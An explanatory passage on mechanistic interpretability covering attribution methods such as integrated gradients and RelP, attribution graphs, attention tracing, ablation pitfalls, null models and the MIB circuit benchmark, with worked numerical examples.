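With ten points, the example above uses activations of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other seven, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.9. With 100 points, the estimate is 0.99.

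*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied the idea to connections by moving the whole input gradually from $x'$ to $x$ instead of moving one unit's activation. This also makes it possible to score connections by the divergence between the altered model's output probabilities and the original's, a measure that suits any task. A single gradient would not work with this score, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so the gradient there is zero for every connection.

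The drawback is that using $n$ points takes about $n$ times as long, and using too few makes the average inaccurate. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes.

### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass because it changes how the gradient is calculated instead of averaging many gradients. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) adapted it from an older method for explaining which parts of an input a network relied on. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and the connections between them.

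The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, RelP treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, fixed at its value on the current input:

| Operation | Ordinary calculation | Part that RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i$ divided by the overall size of the stream | The size of the stream |
| Gate nonlinearity (SiLU) | $g\,s(g)$, where $s(g)$ lies between 0 and 1 | $s(g)$ |
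| Attention | Values from earlier tokens, weighted by attention shares | The attention shares |

The score of a unit is then the change in its activation multiplied by the gradient in this simplified model:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

Gated MLPs need one more adjustment, the half rule, which halves the gradient through the multiplication. With $s$ frozen, a gated neuron's activation is $s\,g\,u$, where $s$ is a constant and $g$ and $u$ are readings of the residual stream. If $s = 1$, $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the activation is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for $g$ and 3 × 2 = 6 for $u$, which add up to 12, twice the activation. Without the half rule, each gated neuron on a path would double the path's score, so a path through five of them would score 32 times too high.

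Arora and colleagues prove that, with the half rule and a zero baseline, the scores going into a layer add up to the scores coming out of it. But individual scores can still differ from the effects of ablation. Suppose one earlier unit supplies all of $g$ in the example and another supplies all of $u$. Removing either one reduces the activation from 6 to 0, so each has an exact effect of 6. RelP gives each a score of 3 because it divides the credit between them.

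RelP was far more accurate than a single ordinary gradient in some tests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to name the indirect object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the eight models they tested, mainly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

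The case for RelP is much stronger for individual neurons than for large components. Arora and colleagues also ran a public benchmark on Llama 3.1 that traces connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Across five tasks, RelP and the ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08, the best IG variant averaged 0.10, and random scores averaged 0.74.

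### Direct and total effects

A connection score can include or exclude a unit's effects through other units. For example, suppose unit A feeds unit B with a weight of 1.5 and unit C with a weight of −1, and B feeds C with a weight of 2. If A's activation is 2 and no other inputs affect B or C, B's activation is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and C's is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4.

| Change | B | C | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
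| None | 3 | 4 | – |
| Remove A, but hold B at 3 | 3 | 6 | A's direct effect: 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Remove A and let B respond | 0 | 0 | A's total effect: 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Remove B | 0 | −2 | B's effect: 4 − (−2) = 6 |

In this example, A inhibits C by 2 directly but excites it by 6 through B, so its total effect on C is 4. (For simplicity, C can go below zero.) The total effect predicts how C changes if A is removed. A wiring diagram needs the direct effects, −2 from A and 6 from B, because they add up to C's value of 4. Adding the total effects, 4 from A and 6 from B, would give 10 because it counts the route through B twice.

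To get direct effects from RelP, Arora and colleagues also freeze the MLP layers between the two neurons. The backward pass can then travel only along the residual stream and through attention heads, whose attention weights are held fixed. A single pass sums the effects along all these routes, including the tens of thousands that pass through several heads.

The raw score of a connection does not show whether it matters for the output, because the receiving unit may have no influence there. Arora and colleagues therefore rescale it by the receiver's own contribution. If $v_t$ is the activation of the receiving neuron, the flow along the connection is

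$$\mathrm{Flow}(s\to t) = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}(s\to t)}{v_t}\;\mathrm{RelP}(t)$$

In the example, suppose C contributes 2 to the final score. The flow from A to C is (−2 / 4) × 2 = −1, and the flow from B to C is (6 / 4) × 2 = 3. B contributes 3 in total, all of which depends on A, so the flow from A to B is also 3. A's two flows, −1 and 3, add up to its total contribution of 2.

### Testing the connections

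Arora and colleagues tested connection scores on the same subject-verb agreement tasks they had used to compare neurons with other units. They selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections per example. They then kept the strongest connections, dropped neurons that had lost all their inputs or all their outputs, and measured the faithfulness and completeness of the remaining circuit.

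The paper compares ten-step IG, RelP with total effects and RelP with direct effects. RelP with direct effects did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. The paper also reports "high completeness" here, which presumably means a low score, since lower is better.

The paper describes these 100,000 connections as 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 out of 500,000 is 20%. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so 500,000 is right if each pair counts once. Ten per cent would be correct if each pair counted twice, once in each direction, but signals in a transformer pass only from earlier layers to later ones. The circuit may instead have had about 50,000 connections, which the paper gives rounded to the nearest power of ten. Neurons in the same layer also cannot feed each other, so there are fewer than 500,000 candidates, and 100,000 would be more than 20% of them.

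The number of connections in the circuit matters more than the percentage, because even 50,000 are far too many to read when the task is only to choose between two forms of a verb. In the earlier comparison, about 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1, and 200 neurons form at most 19,900 pairs. The two tests are not strictly comparable, partly because the formulas for connections use a zero baseline, but they suggest that ranking neurons gives a smaller circuit than ranking connections.

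It is also unclear how directly the test examined connections. The paper's only formula for ablation sets neurons to their average activations. If the connection test used this formula unchanged, pruning a connection affected the result only when it also removed a neuron from the circuit. The result would then show that direct effects identify the right neurons, which is weaker evidence that each remaining connection is real.

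### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a question that seems to need an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly. They wrote 50 such questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-following version of the model, and began its reply with "Answer:" so that the next word would be the answer.

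For the score they used the sum of the five highest logits, with a zero baseline, and they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum. For the Dallas question, this gave 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | One responds to various places in Texas |
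| State | 6 | One responds to the word in several languages |
| Capital | 6 | One responds to Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | One is in layer 6 and one in layer 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | All have "capital" in their descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | One promotes or responds to words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found for a similar prompt in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of neurons.

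To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all but "state". For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

They also tested one neuron on all 50 questions. The highest-scoring member of the "say a capital" group is in layer 23 and was automatically described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of the questions, varying its activation between zero and twice the normal level changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is better evidence than the group tests because it covers the whole dataset, whereas the researchers chose the neurons and the multiplier in the group tests for one question.

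The other 234 neurons remain unexplained, and these tests do not rule out a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step more directly. They traced a second prompt about Oakland to find features for California, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", California's capital. Changing the state would not have had this effect if the answer had depended only on a direct association with Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps but also uses a shortcut alongside them.

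Tracing many inputs can also reveal a role that a neuron's description misses. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems and found, for each of the ten digits, at least one neuron whose contribution depended on whether the sum ended in that digit. One neuron contributes when the sum ends in 7, but its automatic description mentions the format of years and US presidents. When a sum ending in 7 was randomly paired with one that did not, the neuron contributed more to the sum ending in 7 in 99% of pairs. As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 or 7, and found nothing much better than chance.

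### Attribution graphs

The graphs behind the Claude results use features from a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained to imitate all of a model's MLP layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

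$$y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}a^{k} + e^{\ell}$$

where the matrices $W^{k\to\ell}$ contain the features' output directions and $e^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction error.

Without the errors, the features form a replacement model that can run on its own. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by including only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in each layer build up as the replacement model runs.

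To trace one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back as fixed terms and freeze the attention shares and the normalisation. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match is guaranteed because the errors are defined as whatever was missing, so it is no evidence that the features work in the same way as the original neurons.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the prompt tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the direct effect of $s$ on $t$, $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s\to t}$ combines the virtual weight with all the routes through frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinearity. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

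A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path to the output and add up the products. In the three-unit example, C's inputs of −2 from A and 6 from B become 0.25 and 0.75, and B gets all its input from A. A's influence on C is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, and B's is 0.75. Taking absolute values prevents strong connections of opposite sign from cancelling, but the influence doesn't show whether a unit excites or inhibits the output.

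Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained amount by about 20%. In the graph for one acronym prompt, the default setting leaves 55 nodes, whose features and tokens account for 70% of the input to the important nodes. A looser setting leaves 236 nodes and raises that share to 87%. Researchers then group similar features by hand, as they did to form the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups.

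Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. On a prompt that compares Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen, a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides an interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers, so it misrepresents the original model if the model works that way.

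Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some traces fail because of error nodes. In one case, the model refused a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Neuron graphs have no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that their features outperform neurons, but Arora and colleagues object that the neurons in that comparison were chosen by how active they were instead of by how much they contributed.

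Graphs of active units can also miss the effects of inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress the features that make the model decline to answer. This suppression is important when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features are inactive and so do not appear in the graph. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and included features that were active on either prompt. A good comparison input is therefore useful even when a method can compute its scores without one.

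Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs on open models, where outsiders can check the results. Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### What frozen attention leaves out

RelP and attribution graphs both treat attention shares as fixed numbers, so they can show that a head copied information from one token to another, but not why it attended to the source token. For some behaviours, the main thing to explain is why heads attend where they do.

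Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it selected "Sally" from all the earlier words. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph leads back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

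Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. Before an attention head sets its shares, it gives each earlier token a score. The score depends on the stream $x_q$ at the token that is attending (the query) and the stream $x_k$ at the token that may receive attention (the key). If each stream is a sum of feature directions, $f_i$ with activations $a_i$ at the query and $f_j$ with activations $b_j$ at the key, the score separates into pairs:

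$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,f_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed after training, but how much two features add to the attention score depends on their activations. If a query feature with an activation of 2 and a key feature with an activation of 3 have an interaction weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The analyst sorts the feature pairs by the size of their contributions and examines the largest. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens.

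The analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. The number of routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between two layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and tracing only between neighbouring layers, so that each route passes through at most one head. They can then calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. The disadvantage is that effects through the MLPs, which are linear with transcoder features, become nonlinear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

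For the Aunt Sally text, the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as a name that followed "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the attention-score calculations of a selected 3 to 10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. When they also held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because the other heads could no longer compensate for the change.

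In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct. Moving these features to another option could change which letter the model output. This supports an explanation that the earlier graphs had suggested but could not be used to test.

In another case, summing over heads hides why the model's answers differ. The model says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but different heads carry the signal. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it does not. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads' attention scores. The two sets of heads showed the same pattern when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23.

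The method explains attention scores more directly than attention shares, which depend on competition between tokens. To turn scores into shares, a head raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets about 88% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 3, the first token's share falls to 50%, even though its own features have not changed. An analyst therefore has to examine the tokens that received little attention as well as the one that received the most, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases of inhibition among them. Many current models also include a token's position in the attention calculation without storing it in the residual stream, so the features alone cannot explain the effect of position.

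Errors also remain an obstacle. Kamath and colleagues could explain how the model used the "correct answer" features in the multiple-choice question, but they could not fully explain how it determined which answer was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

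## Checking a traced circuit

A trace produces a list of units and connections, usually with a description of what each group of units does. The analyst needs separate tests to confirm the circuit, because the scores used to select its parts cannot also validate them. The circuit should be sufficient for the behaviour, which faithfulness measures, and necessary for it, which completeness measures. Each connection should also contribute to the behaviour, because the same units connected differently would perform a different computation. The role the analyst assigns to a unit should predict the results of new interventions.

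Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give an example of such a prediction. Suppose someone claims that certain features hold the carry in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25 = 42 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 = 77 it is 0. If the analyst copies those features from the second problem into the first, the model should answer 32, which is not the answer to either problem. In their tests, the best predictions were right for 65% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. Either these models do not rely on a single carry, or the search did not find where they store it. On multiple-choice science questions, predictions from the claim that a model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter were right more often, at 84% and 88%.

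### The replacement value

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice can change which circuit looks best. Suppose the score for a plural verb depends on three units:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + s - 4) + 0.5\,t$$

Unit $b$ is 4 on every input, while $s$ and $t$ are both 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. For a plural subject, the full score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An analyst who can keep only one unit gets these values for faithfulness:

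| Value given to the other two units | Keep only $s$ | Keep only $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average over equal numbers of plural and singular inputs | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Activity from a singular input | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Zero ablation favours $t$ because it removes the constant 4 from $b$, and $s$ can't pass the threshold without that constant. The other two choices favour $s$. The calculation needs $b$, but $b$ carries no information about whether the subject is plural, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on the question being asked.

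The other replacement values have problems too. If a unit is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 5, which later layers never normally receive. Activity from another input is always realistic for each unit separately, but the combination of old and new activity may not be. The other input also helps define the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if a random name replaces a person's name in that input, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

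*CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit analysis, warns that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Each research group's code tends to have one ablation method built in, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often faithfulness picks the worse of two circuits. They started from known circuits and swapped some parts for others to make many circuits of equal size. They calculated faithfulness from how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then ran each circuit on new prompts and checked how often it gave the full model's answer or, in the year-completion task, a valid later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

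In the year task, 4.4% of pairs were misranked with activity from other inputs, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros. But zeros did better than averages in comparisons between the published circuit for naming an indirect object and its altered versions, where 3.9% of pairs were misranked with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

These figures are somewhat unfair to zeros and averages, because the check on new prompts always used activity from other inputs. But even when both scores used activity from other inputs, faithfulness misranked 13 to 24% of pairs of circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. Many of these errors were probably small. Among the altered circuits in language models, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was one percentage point, although the loss was at least five points for 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs.

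To find the cause, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original activity on some of the connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on new prompts. In 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically the excluded inputs of a single component. The count of 96 is generous because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, but it is good evidence that replaced signals outside a circuit can determine how faithful the circuit appears. An analyst should therefore repeat the test with a second replacement value before preferring one circuit to another.

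### Ablating units or connections

A test that ablates whole units can't check the connections between the units it keeps. In the three-unit example of the previous section, A excites C through B and also inhibits C directly, and C's activation is 4. Suppose a trace finds only the path from A to B to C and misses the inhibition. If the analyst ablates every unit outside the circuit, the direct inhibition remains because A and C are both in the circuit, so C is still 4 and faithfulness is 1. If the analyst instead ablates every connection outside the circuit, the inhibition disappears and C rises to 6. With a zero baseline, faithfulness is then 6 / 4 = 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the circuit lacks something that normally suppresses the behaviour.

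### When other units compensate

Ablating an important unit may have little effect because another unit takes over. Suppose unit U has an activation of 3, a backup unit V has an activation of ReLU(2 − U), and the output is their sum. Normally, V is inactive and the output is 3. When the analyst sets U to 0, V rises to 2, so the output falls by only 1 and U appears to contribute 1 instead of 3.

If the analyst removes U but holds V at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows U's full contribution of 3. A gradient also gives the right answer here, because a tiny change in U does not activate V. The backup, V, is harder to find because removing it alone changes nothing and it does not appear in a graph of active units. To find it, the analyst has to remove U and look for units that become more active.

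An artificial network can compensate in this way within a single run, without changing its weights, because later units respond to the changed input. Normalisation can add to the effect by scaling up whatever remains, as it did in Drori's pruned circuits.

Researchers call this kind of repair in language models the Hydra effect. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on borrowing methods from network neuroscience, suggests measuring the redundancy behind this effect, for example by checking whether the units that take over are unusually well connected to one another. The paper reports no experiments, so how well this would work is unknown.

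### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this wiring could run video games, and it gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment. They simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

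The experiment closest to ablation in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" forced one transistor at a time to stay on and recorded whether each video game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

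By the usual reasoning, the 186 transistors in the second row are specific to one game, and some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. Transistors form simple parts such as adders, which any program can use. A transistor looked specific to *Donkey Kong* because that game happened to need it to start and the other two did not. A fourth game might have needed it too, which would have moved it to the row for two games. Testing more games can only shorten the list of transistors that seem specific to *Donkey Kong*.

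The other analyses also found patterns that said little about how the chip works:

- An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting it.
- Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet treating transistors as independent failed badly at predicting the joint activity of 64 of them.
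- Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those of a brain, which were by-products of the computation.
- A method that tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. It missed the influence in the other direction.
- A summary of all the transistors in six collective variables recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

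None of these results led to the engineering textbook's account, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. The wiring was still valuable because the simulation depended on it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the ablations would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one addition, so that each failure pointed to a particular function.

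Circuits traced on narrow inputs carry the same risk. In the capitals case, one neuron switched many answers from a capital to its state, but all 50 questions asked about state capitals. The neuron might do the same for questions about governors or state flowers, in which case "say a capital" would be the wrong description. An analyst should therefore test the circuit on inputs for which the proposed role and its most likely alternatives would produce different results.

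*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, argues in reply that the chip is a misleading comparison. Engineers designed its levels to be independent, so a game's programmer never has to think about transistors. Brains and trained networks lack this separation. Learning gradually adjusts their connections to improve the behaviour of the whole system, which may be why their single units often correspond to something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording also urge caution about generalising from processors to brains. They add that damage to a brain is even harder to interpret, because other regions can take over from the damaged one.

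The reply is a plausible defence of studying what units respond to, and interpretable neurons in language models support it. It does not justify the inference from ablation, which can fail in any system whose parts serve several behaviours. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues the opposite, that the chip's lesson applies fully to AI. However, he describes activation patching as a way of making correlation maps, although patching involves changing the model and observing the result.

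### Is the circuit specific to its task?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for the language-model equivalent of Donkey Kong transistors, using six tasks and five models. Removing any large set of components harms a model, so the study compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. It defines necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

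If ablating the random set lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and ablating the circuit instead lowers it to 35%, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. Most circuits passed this test. But a circuit that is necessary for one task may be necessary for every task, so the study also ablated each task's circuit and measured the effect on the other tasks.

Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit. Depending on the attribution method, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 29.4 or 26.8 points for circuits made of single neurons. The neuron circuits were therefore much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

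The neurons' specificity is relative to the five other tasks, which is the same weakness as in the three-game experiment. Only the easy and hard versions of the same science test had neuron circuits that clearly overlapped. Testing a wider range of related tasks might reveal more shared neurons.

The circuit found also depended on the attribution method. Integrated gradients and RelP found circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit that only one method finds should therefore count as a hypothesis until a second method or a direct ablation supports it.

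### Null models

A null model shows what result to expect by chance. A circuit can be compared with random circuits that share its basic properties, and the quality of the comparison depends on which properties are chosen. According to *A Path Already Walked*, a null model should preserve the architecture, layer order, connection density and each unit's degree (its number of connections).

Degree matters because well-connected units look important in almost any analysis. Suppose two layers of 1,000 units have 10,000 connections between them, which is 1% of the possible pairs. A traced circuit contains 20 units from each layer, with 40 connections between them. Random groups of this size would have about 400 × 0.01 = 4 connections, so the circuit seems ten times as densely connected as expected.

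But suppose each unit in the circuit has 30 connections to the other layer, three times the average. The expected number is then

$$\frac{(20\times30)\times(20\times30)}{10{,}000} = 36$$

The 40 connections are now unremarkable. The circuit's units are well connected in general, and there is little sign that they connect preferentially to one another.

An analyst can build such a null model by picking two connections between the same pair of layers, say A to C and B to D, and replacing them with A to D and B to C. Each swap preserves every unit's degree, and many swaps randomise the wiring. If the real circuit scores higher than 995 of 1,000 randomised versions, chance and degree are unlikely to explain its score. The null model for projections from the visual cortex likewise kept the frequency of each target area and randomised only the combinations.

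Using a null model does not stop the analyst's choices from affecting the result. *A Path Already Walked* warns that the threshold for counting a connection, the prompts and the null model itself can each change it. The analyst should fix these choices on one set of data and test the circuit on another.

### Networks with known circuits

The most direct way to test a tracing method is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the program has a known place in the network. InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of semi-synthetic transformers that contain specified circuits.

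Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model to name the indirect object through a known circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing would give about 0.5. The best method, a form of integrated gradients, reached 0.81, but exact activation patching of one connection at a time reached only 0.28. They suggest that exact patching scored low because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of ablating one connection may not predict the effect of ablating many.

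Known circuits also show that even perfect agreement with a model on new prompts does not identify its mechanism. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues used integrated gradients to find 30 different circuits, all the same size as the true one. On average, these circuits gave the model's answer on 100% of new prompts, but at most one of them can be the true circuit.

Circuits found in real models are less reliable as ground truth. The published circuit for naming the indirect object matched the full model's answer on 99% of new prompts, but one for completing Python documentation matched it on only 34%.

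These tests check where a circuit is but not whether its description is right. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for this and uses InterpBench to build a benchmark for explanations.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit-finding methods on four real models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are naming the indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Ablated connections take their activity from another input. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections. MIB then calculates two scores:

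$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. The circuit that lacked A's inhibition of C, with a faithfulness of 1.5, would score better on CPR and worse on CMD. CMD is therefore more suitable for explaining what a model does.

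These are some of the CMD scores on the private test data:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, one gradient | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Connections, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Connections, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
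| Average of four methods (2025) | 0.03 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Selecting connections with stable signs (2025) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

The last two rows come from a public competition in which three teams entered eight methods, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Combining several methods often helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. But the gains were small where the older scores were already close to zero, and the second of these methods did much worse than a single gradient on multiple choice in Llama. Arora and colleagues also used MIB to compare RelP with other methods. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

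Whole components do badly partly because MIB counts each one as all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit of components can't be small.

CMD can also be low even when the circuits small enough to read are unfaithful. If every circuit with less than 1% of the connections had a faithfulness of 0, and every larger one had a faithfulness of 1, CMD would be about 0.01, among the best scores on the benchmark. Anyone who wants a readable circuit should check the faithfulness of the smallest circuits separately.

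### Signs of a faulty circuit

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The trace missed a second pathway | The behaviour survives the ablation of the whole circuit |
| The circuit suits one replacement value | Its rank changes with zeros, averages or activity from another input |
| The trace missed an inhibitory connection | Faithfulness is 1 when units are ablated but above 1 when connections are |
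| A backup unit compensates | Ablation has a larger effect when later units stay at their original values |
| The circuit serves every task | Ablating it harms unrelated tasks just as much |
| The inputs were too narrow | The described role fails on a new kind of input |
| The circuit is only a set of well-connected units | Random circuits with the same degrees score as highly |
| The attribution method shaped the result | A second method finds a different circuit for the same task |
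| The description is wrong | Copying a unit's activity from another input gives an answer that the description did not predict |

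## What tracing a whole model would require

Each circuit traced so far explains one behaviour or one output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the more ambitious goal of finding interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold for every input. Their own graphs don't meet this goal because each is valid for only one prompt. Tracing a whole model to that standard requires full access to its weights and a lot of computing power. It is harder to find inputs on which every connection acts, and harder still to turn the results into something a person can follow.

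### Who can trace a model

Researchers with an artificial network's weights can record all its units on millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged units. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts this with brain research, in which scientists record only some neurons and soon lose access to them because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change. Separate teams can also study the same artificial network and build on each other's findings. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 of one InceptionV1 layer as a car detector.

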